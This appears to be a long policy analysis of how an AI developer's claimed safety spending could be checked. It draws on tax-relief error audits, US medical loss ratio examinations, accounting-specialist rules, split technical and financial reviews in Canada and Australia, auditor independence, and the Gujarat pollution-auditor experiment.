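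The official who audits HMRC considered even 5.3% material, and qualified his opinion on its 2025–26 accounts because of error and fraud in the relief, according to the NAO's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*. The losses from before 2020–21 may never be known. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn in the R&D tax relief* (2024) criticises HMRC for not analysing claims systematically until that year. Its own estimate of the total loss depends on the assumption that error and fraud rose in a straight line from zero in 2013–14, so it is a rough guess at best.

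Tax advisers complained instead that HMRC's caseworkers often didn't understand the technology. They said that officials who dealt with companies mainly by letter were rejecting genuine research along with invalid claims. If so, the estimates in the table are less reliable than they look. A caseworker who can't follow a software project may reject a valid claim, which then counts as an error, or accept a bad one that a software engineer would have caught. Canada's tax agency pairs a reviewer for the science with one for the finances.

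The jump from 3.6% to 16.7% is the most useful finding for AI developers, because an agency that examined only suspicious-looking projects could believe for years that nearly all safety spending was genuine. With so few developers, the agency would have to pick projects at random within each company, as in the sampling example for computing jobs. It should also expect to find more honest misunderstanding than fraud, at least in the first few years.

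### The share of premiums that insurers must spend on care

The American medical loss ratio is probably the closest thing to a legal minimum for safety spending. Since 2011 health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of premiums on care and quality improvement for individuals and small groups, and 85% for large groups. In simplified form, the ratio is:

(medical claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − certain taxes and fees)

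The calculation uses three years of data, with an adjustment for small insurers. An insurer that falls short has to pay its customers a rebate.

The insurer's chief executive and chief financial officer, or other officers in their place, attest to the figure, according to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). No outside practitioner has to sign it. This is attestation only in the loose sense, since the officers work for the company. CMS checks the submitted forms internally and chooses some insurers for a full examination.

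CCIIO's *Medical Loss Ratios* (2019), a slide presentation from the CMS office in charge, describes how these examinations work. The office picks some insurers at random and others because of complaints, signs of risk or a request from a state. The office pays for the examination. Insurers have 30 days to hand over their policies and data, including a list of every programme whose cost they counted as quality improvement. The examiners then test each part of the form, following 24 written procedures that the office wrote with state insurance commissioners.

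CMS examiners have strong powers over insurers. CustomsMobile's *Access to facilities and records* requires an insurer to give them access to its premises, records and computer systems, and to those of its parent and subsidiaries. After the examiners share their preliminary findings, the insurer has 30 days to respond. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations* allows the government to then order the insurer to correct its methods and pay any rebates it owes, with interest. CMS publishes the results, unlike bank examiners.

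Although the examiners have legal power to see everything, their examinations provide fairly modest assurance in accounting terms. CMS's *MLR Examinations* describes the tests as agreed-upon procedures, and the reports use the language of limited assurance, stating that apart from the listed errors, "nothing came to our attention".

CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination of Alliance Health and Life* (2026) shows that examiners can find errors in figures that executives have attested to. The Michigan insurer reported a ratio of 86.4% for its large-group business in 2022, and its chief executive and chief financial officer both attested to it. The examiners cut the ratio to 84.2%, which was below the legal minimum, and the insurer owed $944,406 in rebates.

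Part of the problem was how the insurer classified costs. Over three years, it had overstated its quality improvement spending for large groups by $1.7 million because it included costs such as rent, depreciation, membership dues and payments to vendors for other services. Some of these costs clearly didn't qualify, and the insurer couldn't produce adequate records for others.

A larger error, of $4.9 million, came from drug prices. The insurer paid a middleman more for prescriptions than the middleman paid the pharmacies, and counted the whole amount as medical claims. By rough calculation, correcting this error alone would have pushed the ratio just below 85%, while correcting only the quality improvement errors wouldn't have. A developer could inflate its safety spending in the same way if its safety team bought computing from a sister company at a mark-up. Examiners would need access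 to both companies to detect the mark-up.

Errors matter most when an insurer is near the minimum medical loss ratio. CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination of Tufts Associated Health Maintenance* (2025) lowered the insurer's large-group ratio in Massachusetts from 84.9% to 84.4%, which raised the rebate it owed from about $624,000 to $3.7 million.

In both cases a state regulator had already examined the insurer's finances for some of the same years and reported no findings. Such examinations mainly check whether an insurer can pay its claims, so the officials weren't necessarily careless. An insurer's accounts can be in order while its ratio is wrong, and a regulator who isn't checking the ratio won't notice the error.

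Some of the misreporting was more than careless bookkeeping. In the Federal Register (2022), the US health department described "bonuses" that some insurers paid to doctors and hospitals whenever the ratio would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. Sometimes the money went to a parent company that treated no patients. Examiners also found that some insurers had counted marketing, lobbying and their vendors' profits as spending on quality improvement.

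An AI developer could do the equivalent by paying an affiliated safety institute in late December whatever amount the developer needed to reach its minimum. An accountant would find a real invoice and bank transfer. The department responded by letting insurers count a bonus only if payment depends on clear, measurable standards of care.

The department also limited the quality improvement expenses insurers can report to costs directly related to improving quality. An insurer can count staff pay and benefits for time spent on quality work, but not a share of office rent or general software, which it would have needed anyway. Before the change, many insurers assigned indirect costs to quality programmes more or less arbitrarily, and examination reports show that they often lacked records to support the amounts, according to Georgetown CHIR's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive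 Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*.

A rule for safety spending could borrow this test, but excluding all shared equipment would leave out the computing cluster, which makes up most of what a safety team uses. Counting only the hours in which safety jobs ran would keep the purpose of the insurers' rule and avoid the idle-chip problem.

From 2017, insurers could also report a flat 0.8% of premiums as quality improvement, however much they had really spent. A federal court struck this down in 2021, and the department went back to requiring itemised costs. A regulator who counted a flat half of all dual-purpose work as safety spending might face a similar challenge unless the statute allowed it.

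The 0.8% also indicates a limit to the comparison. The disputed category is a small part of an insurer's numerator, which is mostly medical bills that are relatively easy to recognise, but it is the whole numerator of a safety spending ratio. If insurance examiners keep finding rent and membership dues in a small category that has been defined in law for more than a decade, examiners of AI research should expect far more disputes.

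The examinations are also slow and rare. CCIIO completed just over 50 between March 2014 and January 2019. The report on Alliance came out three and a half years after the end of the year it examined, and the report on Tufts came out five and a half years after. Each was the insurer's first federal examination of the ratio. At that pace, an examiner would be asking about AI experiments long after many of the researchers had left. A government could examine a handful of developers every year, but only if it had qualified examiners.

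### Who in government could do it

In late 2026 four public bodies look like the most plausible candidates. None of them has a mandate to check safety spending.

| Body | Power to obtain records | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Tests models and develops standards |
| AI Security Institute, UK | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Tests models and does safety research |
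| AI Office, European Commission | Yes, to enforce the EU's AI Act | Supervises developers of general-purpose models |
| New office under New York's RAISE Act | For the disclosures and reports that the act requires | Oversees developers' safety plans and incident reports |

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate anyone. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. That money may be enough to test a few models well, but no law requires developers to show CAISI their ledgers.

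The British institute is much better equipped. In 2025 it had a budget of around £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the leading AI companies. Its researchers could probably judge the purpose of an experiment as well as any technical auditor. But Parliament has given the institute no power to demand records, and most of the companies it would want to examine are headquartered in the United States.

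The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the four. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

However, the Commission has to use them to enforce the act, which sets no minimum for safety spending. The closest provision is in the EU's code of practice, whose signatories promise appropriate resources, including money and computing power, for the people who manage the most serious risks. An official could ask a signatory what it had provided but, without a number or a definition, couldn't judge whether it was enough. Anyone who tried to check OpenAI's 20% pledge would have the same difficulty.

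New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act creates an office that will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which examines banks and insurers. The office's staff can learn from colleagues who know how to demand records, write up findings and follow up on them. But those colleagues don't know machine learning, and the act covers safety plans and serious incidents, not budgets.

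The government bodies with the most technical skill have little power, and few people at the ones with power could judge an experiment. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy officials or worked on promoting AI. A government could combine skill with power by giving the British institute a legal right of access, or by having New York's examiners bring in outside specialists.

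An office of fewer than 30 people could check six companies. In the earlier sampling example, an engineer needed about 500 hours to check one company's computing jobs, and a sample large enough to settle a close case would have taken up to 2,250 hours. For six companies, the larger sample would take 13,500 hours a year, or about eight full-time engineers. Having two people judge every job would double that to about 16, and the office would also need some accountants and lawyers.

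Hiring those engineers would be harder than paying for the office. The ordinary American federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000. The leading laboratories have offered researchers base salaries of well over $300,000, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary. Some people will accept lower pay for the work, as the British institute's staff shows. But an agency that needs only sixteen engineers could lose a quarter of its expertise if four resigned.

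Congress addressed this problem for American bank regulators in 1989, when it let several financial agencies set their own pay outside the ordinary government scale as part of the law that dealt with the collapse of the thrifts. Even at $500,000 each, sixteen engineers would cost $8 million a year, about 1% of the $600 million that the developer in the earlier examples reported as safety spending.

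## Dividing the work between accountants and engineers

A government agency can send accountants and engineers to the same company and publish one set of findings. Private auditors can also combine the two professions, but someone has to sign their report. Three arrangements are plausible for a safety spending claim, and they differ mainly in who signs for what.

| Arrangement | Who judges the projects | Who checks the costs | Who signs |
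|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant with a specialist | An engineer working for the accounting firm | Accountants | The accounting firm, for everything |
| Joint team | Engineers, in discussion with accountants | Accountants, in discussion with engineers | One team leader, from either profession, for everything |
| Split sign-off | A technical auditor | An accounting firm | Each signs for its own part |

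### When an accounting firm hires an engineer

Accountants already use outside experts under detailed rules. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* applies when an audit firm engages a specialist, a person or firm with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing. The AICPA's counterpart is AU-C 620. O'Reilly's *AU-C 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Specialist* lists actuaries, petroleum engineers and property appraisers as typical specialists.

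Both standards cover audits of accounts, but the attestation rules are similar. For compliance work, the version of the PCAOB's *AT Section 601 paragraph 43* used until 2020 referred practitioners to AS 1210. The AICPA's AT-C 205 requires practitioners to understand enough of the specialist's field, as Unified Compliance notes in its index of the rules.

Under AS 1210, an accounting firm that wanted an engineer to classify safety projects would have to:

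- look into the engineer's licence or certification, experience with this type of work, and reputation;
- find out whether the engineer has ties to the AI developer, such as past employment, shares or relatives on the staff;
- agree with the engineer, and document, who will test the developer's data and who will evaluate its methods and assumptions;
- review the engineer's report and compare it with the rest of the evidence.

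The accounting firm can't use an engineer who lacks the necessary skill. It can use one with ties to the developer if it does additional checks, though it may prefer to find someone else. In AI safety, skill is hard to verify because no licence exists, and many of the best-qualified people used to work for the companies they would be checking.

The PCAOB treats information technology as a branch of auditing, so specialists in it come under the ordinary rules for supervising an audit team rather than AS 1210. Finding out who can change a project label in the job database is clearly information technology work, but judging whether researchers learned from an experiment how to make models honest probably isn't. An engineer who does both could therefore come under two standards.

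The PCAOB staff paper *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) lists mistakes that inspectors have seen. Some auditors put the report of a company's specialist in the file and did nothing else with it. Others tested the financial data that a specialist had used but not the other data, such as the geological data behind an estimate of oil reserves. In a safety spending claim, the job logs and project labels are the equivalent of the geological data.

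The staff paper also describes a petroleum engineer who works for an oil company, reports to its chief financial officer and earns more when profits rise. An auditor would need more persuasive evidence before relying on that engineer's estimates. A developer's head of safety research who labels the projects and owns a lot of the company's shares is in much the same position.

The accounting firm alone is responsible for the opinion. AUASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for the Conclusion* makes this explicit in Australia's standard on experts employed by the client, and the same principle applies to experts the auditor brings in. Under the AICPA's attestation rules, a clean report can't mention the specialist, in case readers think the specialist shares the firm's responsibility. The public would read that a developer spent $600 million on safety without learning who judged the $200 million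 of dual-purpose work. Legislators who want the report to name the specialists will have to override this rule.

### Can the accountant evaluate the engineer?

These rules create a puzzle:

1. The accounting firm hires an engineer because its own staff can't tell which projects are safety work.
2. Before relying on the engineer's classifications, the firm has to evaluate them, including whether the methods were appropriate and the assumptions reasonable.
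3. Evaluating a method in machine learning takes knowledge of machine learning.
4. The firm therefore either didn't need the engineer or can't evaluate the engineer's work.

The PCAOB staff acknowledge that a specialist's work is "highly technical in nature and often is not entirely transparent to ...".

An older rule mostly avoided this problem by making the specialist responsible for the methods and assumptions. Auditors would ordinarily use the specialist's findings unless they seemed unreasonable (PCAOB website). The PCAOB replaced this rule with closer supervision for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. Its inspections had shown that practice varied (PCAOB, *Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists*). The large audit firms' association supported supervision that becomes stricter as the risk rises (CAQ, 2017).

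The profession replies that the puzzle's third statement is too strong. *International Standard on Auditing 620*, reposted by Masomo Msingi, requires an auditor to understand only enough to set the expert's task and judge the result, which takes less knowledge than doing the work. A judge who knows no medicine can reject a medical expert who read the wrong patient's records. Similarly, an accountant could notice that the engineer had read the project memos but none of the code, or had ignored release notes showing that the "honesty" project was built for the chatbot team.

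*Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley, Kadous and Young, 2015) gives this reply some support. In its experiment, auditors prompted to weigh the arguments for and against were better at spotting information elsewhere in the file that contradicted an estimate, and they didn't need to become valuation experts first.

Interviews with auditors are less encouraging. *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) found that auditors tended to check the pieces of management's model one at a time instead of asking whether the whole made sense. *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (Griffith, 2020), based on interviews with auditors and valuation specialists, found that auditors sometimes made the specialists' work fit the view they already held. An accounting firm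 that wanted to keep a famous AI company as a client could do the same with the work of an engineer who rejected too many projects.

The reply is also weaker for safety research than for the specialists auditors normally use. An auditor can compare an engineer's past estimates with how much oil the fields eventually produced, or an actuary's past assumptions with how long pensioners lived. No later outcome will show that a project was wrongly classified as safety research.

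The best substitute is probably a second engineer, from a different organisation, who classifies a sample of the projects without seeing the first engineer's answers. An accountant can calculate how often the two engineers agree without understanding the experiments. If they agree little more often than chance, as in the example with a kappa of 0.22, the accountant has no good reason to rely on either. AS 1210 doesn't require this comparison, but a law on safety spending could require it.

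### Joint teams in greenhouse gas assurance

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions often pay an accounting firm, an engineering firm or a specialist consultancy to check the figures. Surveys by the International Federation of Accountants suggest that accounting firms do somewhat more than half of sustainability assurance worldwide, but less than half in the United States.

The work needs both accountants and engineers. A haulage company that burns a million litres of diesel emits about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at about 2.7 kilograms per litre. An accountant can check the litres against fuel invoices, but an engineer is more likely to notice that the company used the wrong emission factor for its fuel or left out refrigerant leaks from its lorries. *Examining the Performance of Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Engagement Teams* (Ekasingh, 2015) says that the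 international standard for greenhouse gas assurance requires teams with accounting and other backgrounds.

Putting both professions on a team doesn't ensure that they use each other's knowledge. *The Effect of Diversity and the Mediating Role of Elaboration* asked practitioners about engagements they had completed, and found that effectiveness depended on team processes such as whether members discussed each other's perspectives thoroughly enough. This evidence is fairly weak because the practitioners were assessing their own teams from memory. Kim, Green and Johnstone (2016) ran an experiment, *Biased Evidence Processing by Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Teams*, and found that these teams processed evidence in a biased way.

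A safety spending audit can go wrong if the engineers meet only the researchers, the accountants meet only the finance department, and the two groups first compare notes when the report is nearly finished. By then it may be too late to ask why the chatbot division funded a project that had a convincing safety memo. Planning the audit together would help, as would requiring both an accountant and an engineer to attend the interviews about the largest projects.

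Emissions are also easier to audit than safety spending because outside bodies publish emission factors. If an engineer and an accountant disagree about how much a litre of diesel emits, they can look up the factor. There is no published factor for the share of an honesty experiment that counts as safety, so a joint team would have to reach agreement itself or accept its leader's decision.

An accountant or an engineer could lead the engagement under ISSA 5000, the IAASB's new standard for sustainability assurance, which applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The leader has to meet much the same test of competence as under ISAE 3000. People who aren't accountants can use ISSA 5000 if they follow rules on ethics and quality management at least as demanding as the accountants' own. An appropriate authority, such as a regulator, decides which rules are demanding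 enough.

A similar standard for AI would let an organisation like METR lead an audit and hire the accountants, instead of the other way round. But METR would first need rules on evidence and record-keeping, which AEF-1 lacks.

### Conflict minerals and a narrow question

The United States tried a different way of opening audits to other professions. A 2012 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule required public companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products helped fund armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some also had to get an independent audit under GAO's standards. An accountant could do the audit as an attestation, or a firm without accountants could do it as a "performance audit".

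The SEC made this workable by keeping the audit narrow. The auditor had to check whether the company had designed its investigation in line with a recognised framework and had truthfully described what it did, but didn't have to find out where the metal came from.

A safety spending law could limit the audit to an equally narrow question, such as whether the developer followed its own published procedure for labelling projects. Accountants and engineers could both answer it and would probably agree. But a developer whose procedure applied the safety label too broadly would pass even if most of the $600 million had gone to product work.

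The rule produced little evidence on which profession did better audits. After a court struck down part of it in 2014, SEC staff required an audit only from companies that chose to describe their products as conflict-free. More than a thousand companies filed reports each year, but only a handful got audits.

### Canada's two reviewers

For decades, the Canada Revenue Agency has had different officials judge the research and the costs when companies claim the tax credit for "scientific research and experimental development". A research and technology advisor, usually a scientist or engineer, decides whether the work qualifies, and a financial reviewer decides which costs qualify.

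The company first describes each project on a form, including the technical uncertainty it faced, the work it did and the advance it sought. The agency accepts many claims as filed and selects others for review. In a review, the advisor reads the descriptions, asks for records that staff made during the work, and often visits to interview them. The advisor then explains in writing which projects qualify, and the company can respond before the decision is final. The financial reviewer checks wages, materials and payments to contractors for the qualifying projects.

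The advisor applies a legal test that the courts have refined. In a 1998 case, Northwest Hydraulic Consultants, the Tax Court asked whether routine engineering could have removed the uncertainty, whether the company had formed and tested hypotheses, and whether it had kept detailed records during the work. The law excludes quality control and routine testing. By analogy, inventing a new test for dangerous abilities would be research, but running it unchanged on every new model would not. A definition of safety spending might well include both, but it should do so explicitly.

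The two officials can't work entirely separately. Suppose a company charges 2,000 hours to a project that qualifies. The financial reviewer can match the hours to the payroll, but it may take an engineer to see that the project needed only 300. The agency therefore expects them to coordinate on such questions.

Canada has also simplified allocation. A company can claim 55% of the wages of staff directly engaged in the research instead of itemising overheads. This would work badly for AI. The researcher in the earlier example cost $1 million in pay and $4 million in computing, and 55% of the pay is only $550,000, far less than the computing cost.

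A company that disagrees with the advisor can ask the advisor's manager for a second review. Once the agency has issued its assessment, the company usually has 90 days to object, and an appeals officer who wasn't involved in the assessment reviews the case. The company can then go to the Tax Court, where a judge who is probably neither an engineer nor an accountant hears the evidence and decides. An AI developer would want a similar appeals process, particularly if one rejected project could push it below a legal minimum for safety spending.

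The accuracy of the Canadian reviews is hard to judge because the agency doesn't appear to publish an error rate from randomly chosen claims, as HMRC began to do in Britain. The amounts that reviewers disallow can't substitute for that rate, because the agency tends to select claims that already look doubtful. The system has lasted a long time, so it's at least practical, but companies have complained for just as long about advisors who interpret the rules differently.

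In its 2025 budget, the Canadian government announced that, from April 2026, companies could choose to have the technical side of a project approved before spending the money. A similar arrangement would suit AI developers well, because an engineer could approve the largest projects in January, before anyone knows whether the company will be short of safety spending in December. At the end of the year, the auditors would still have to check that the researchers had done what they proposed.

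### Australia's two agencies

Australia goes further and gives the two questions to separate agencies. A company registers its research activities with AusIndustry, part of the industry department, within ten months of the end of its financial year. It then claims the tax offset from the Australian Taxation Office, which checks the costs. If AusIndustry makes a formal finding on whether the activities qualify, the finding binds the tax office.

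Tax officials who object to the size of a claim therefore can't overrule a formal technical judgement on those grounds. By contrast, an accounting firm that hires an engineer makes all the final decisions itself. But the split can confuse people, because registration doesn't mean AusIndustry has agreed that the work is research, although a company might easily present it that way. Disputes over activities and costs also start with different agencies, so a company may have to argue about the same project twice.

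The Australian split would suit a country whose technical experts and financial regulators already work in separate institutions. In Britain, for example, the AI Security Institute could classify the projects and an accounting firm could attest to what they cost. The law would need to bind the accountants to the institute's classifications and let the developer appeal against them.

### Three reports on the same $600 million

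In the earlier example, a developer reports that $600 million of its $3 billion in R&D spending went to safety, and the legal minimum is 15%. Suppose engineers reject $130 million of the safety spending as product development, and accountants find the $30 million bookkeeping error. Either correction alone would leave the company above the minimum, but together they lower the ratio to 14.7%.

If an accounting firm hired the engineers, it would add the two errors together and give an adverse opinion. But the developer would presumably argue first that the engineers had been too strict, and the accountants would have to decide the question they understood least. If they agreed with the developer about just $20 million, the ratio would rise to 15.3% and the company would pass.

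With a joint team, the engineers and accountants would have to decide together how to treat the $20 million before the leader signed. This is an improvement if they have worked together from the start, but much less so if the leader is an accountant who has known the client for ten years. Readers would see a single opinion and couldn't tell whether anyone on the team had disagreed.

A split sign-off would show readers which profession approved what. But if each auditor reported only whether its own findings put the company below the minimum, both could say no even when their combined findings put it below, and the company would appear to have complied. The law should therefore require both auditors to report amounts, and require one of them or a regulator to calculate the final ratio.

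The accountants and engineers would also need a common list of projects. Suppose $10 million of the bookkeeping error was in projects that the engineers had already rejected. Subtracting both errors in full would remove that $10 million twice. The correct reduction is $150 million, which leaves $450 million, or exactly 15%, so the company has met the minimum after all.

A split sign-off with a shared project list looks best for a binding minimum, because it leaves the engineers' decision to them and lets outsiders see it. For a voluntary pledge with no threshold, an accounting firm with two independent engineers might be good enough and would be simpler to arrange.

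### The AICPA's venture with an AI insurer

American accountants have recently begun to sell a combined service for AI, though it does not cover safety spending. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the offering as an independent review of the business risks of AI systems. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents.

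Combining a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 certification is closest to a split sign-off, because the accountant signs the report and AIUC issues the certificate. Within AIUC-1, an accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report while AIUC does the technical testing, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. BSI, one such auditor, assesses a client's governance, policies and operational controls. KPMG (2026) reported that one of its own AI platforms went through more than 900 tests.

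AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, it also helps clients fix gaps before it tests them. AIUC's founders argue that it still has a reason to be strict, because its insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. An auditor of safety spending wouldn't have that incentive, because no one files an insurance claim when a project reported as safety work turns out to have been product work.

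Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the joint offering promising. Desai argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole system. Although Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance, the evidence from grant audits and AI evaluators is consistent with this view.

Neither half of the offering covers how much a developer spends on safety, but its timetable would be worth copying. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between yearly audits. An auditor of safety spending could similarly sample 100 chip-hours each quarter instead of 400 at the end of the year. The researchers would still remember the experiments, and the company would not yet know how close it will be to the minimum.

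The AICPA could also help write the criteria. It is revising its SOC 2 criteria and taking public comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). A similar consultation, with engineers among the drafters, could produce a common definition of safety spending. That definition would have to be stricter than AIUC-1, which Zeltser notes does not define "AI agent", leaving each vendor to decide what to submit for certification.

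## Independence from the company being checked

A team of accountants and engineers may be able to classify every project correctly but have reasons not to, because the developer usually pays them and may later offer some of them jobs. Accountants' codes of ethics therefore require independence as well as competence, and they distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor has independence of mind if only the evidence affects the conclusion, and independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about all the auditor's ties to the company would still trust the conclusion.

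An engineer who owns $2 million of a developer's shares but still rejects a third of its safety projects is independent in mind but not in appearance. An engineer who has no ties to the company but admires its founder and approves doubtful projects only appears independent. The codes concentrate on appearance because nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, while shares, fees and past jobs leave records.

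### Five threats

The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats to independence. The AICPA's own list is longer and calls intimidation "undue influence".

| Threat | What it means | Example for safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor gains or loses from the result | An accounting firm earns $50 million a year installing the developer's models for other businesses, and $5 million from checking its safety spending |
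| Self-review | The auditor checks its own work | A consultancy designs the developer's project labels in March and tests them in December |
| Advocacy | The auditor has argued the company's case | A technical auditor tells legislators that the developer spends more on safety than its rivals, then audits the figure |
| Familiarity | The auditor is too close to the people it checks | An engineer classifies projects run by a team they worked on for four years |
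| Intimidation | The company puts pressure on the auditor | The developer hints that an auditor who rejects its largest project won't see the next model |

An auditor can face a threat to independence without being biased. The codes ban some ties outright, such as owning shares in a company whose accounts one audits. For most others, the accounting firm has to judge how serious the threat is, then reduce it or turn down the work. The firm therefore judges its own independence, as it does its own competence.

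### Experts who used to work for the developers

Many of the people best able to tell a safety experiment from a product improvement learned to do so at an AI developer and left with shares. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at organisations that specialise in evaluating the most advanced AI. They worry that excluding everyone with shares in a developer could leave too few qualified auditors.

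One proposed compromise would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company but let other team members own some if they disclose them. It would also let former employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task if a long waiting period would exclude too many people. This might suit a broad audit of a company's safety practices, in which any one task is a small part of the whole. In a spending audit, however, the narrow technical task would be classifying the projects, which can decide whether the company meets the minimum, so the compromise would let in former employees where their judgement matters most.

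A rule could bar people from checking their own former employer but still let them check other developers. Suppose 100 engineers could do the work, and 60 of them used to work for the six companies in the White House accord, ten at each. Barring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would leave 40 engineers, while barring people only from checking their own former employer would leave 90 for each company.

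The narrower ban is flawed if the engineers keep their shares, because someone who still owned part of OpenAI might gain from a finding that Anthropic had missed its minimum. The AICPA also lists this threat, which it calls "adverse interest". Selling the shares would solve the problem, but Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies often can't sell at short notice. Anthropic's planned share offering should make selling easier for its former staff, although companies commonly make insiders wait about six months after a listing.

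### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors depend on the companies they check comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports.

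But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants that reported a payment had spent 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements for what they were paid.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and picked 233 at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

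- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant;
- staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

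Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59% above it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which shows how they had been cheating.

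| Readings between 75% and 100% of the dust limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

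Six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, puts the reduction at 28%.

This result is less solid than the one on false reports, because it depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, and those were the ones that cleaned up.

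The regulator approved similar rules for the whole scheme in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't determine which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe an auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks, and auditors facing checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them. Some weaker evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, since the pollution they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began.

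How much of this carries over to AI depends on what the auditor is checking. Emissions have a true value, which a second instrument can measure a few days later. Payments and chip-hours also have true values that can be checked again. A second team could recount the chip-hours for a sample of jobs, and an auditor who had invented the original figures would have no excuse for the difference.

A second team could also reclassify a sample of projects, but it might honestly disagree with the auditor. If the auditor's pay depended on matching the second team, the auditor would learn to predict that team's opinions, which may be no more accurate than the auditor's own. It would be safer to link pay to facts such as hours, dates and missing logs, and to publish the disagreements on classification.

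There are also far fewer AI developers to compare than there were plants in Gujarat, where hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms made a pattern such as readings bunched below the limit easy to see. If four of six AI developers reported safety spending ratios between 15% and 16% under a 15% minimum, their auditors might have been lenient, or the companies might have aimed for the minimum and reached it. Only repeat checks could show which explanation was right, as they did in Gujarat.

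### Bias that auditors don't notice

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that they were inventing readings. Someone who classifies AI research may instead talk themselves into the answer the company wants.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. One was about research and development costs. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

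The difference of eight percentage points came from only a line in the instructions, without a real client, fee or future contract. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. The consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

Two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, tested whether people could set such a bias aside. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. The advisers also estimated the company's value without showing their clients, and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

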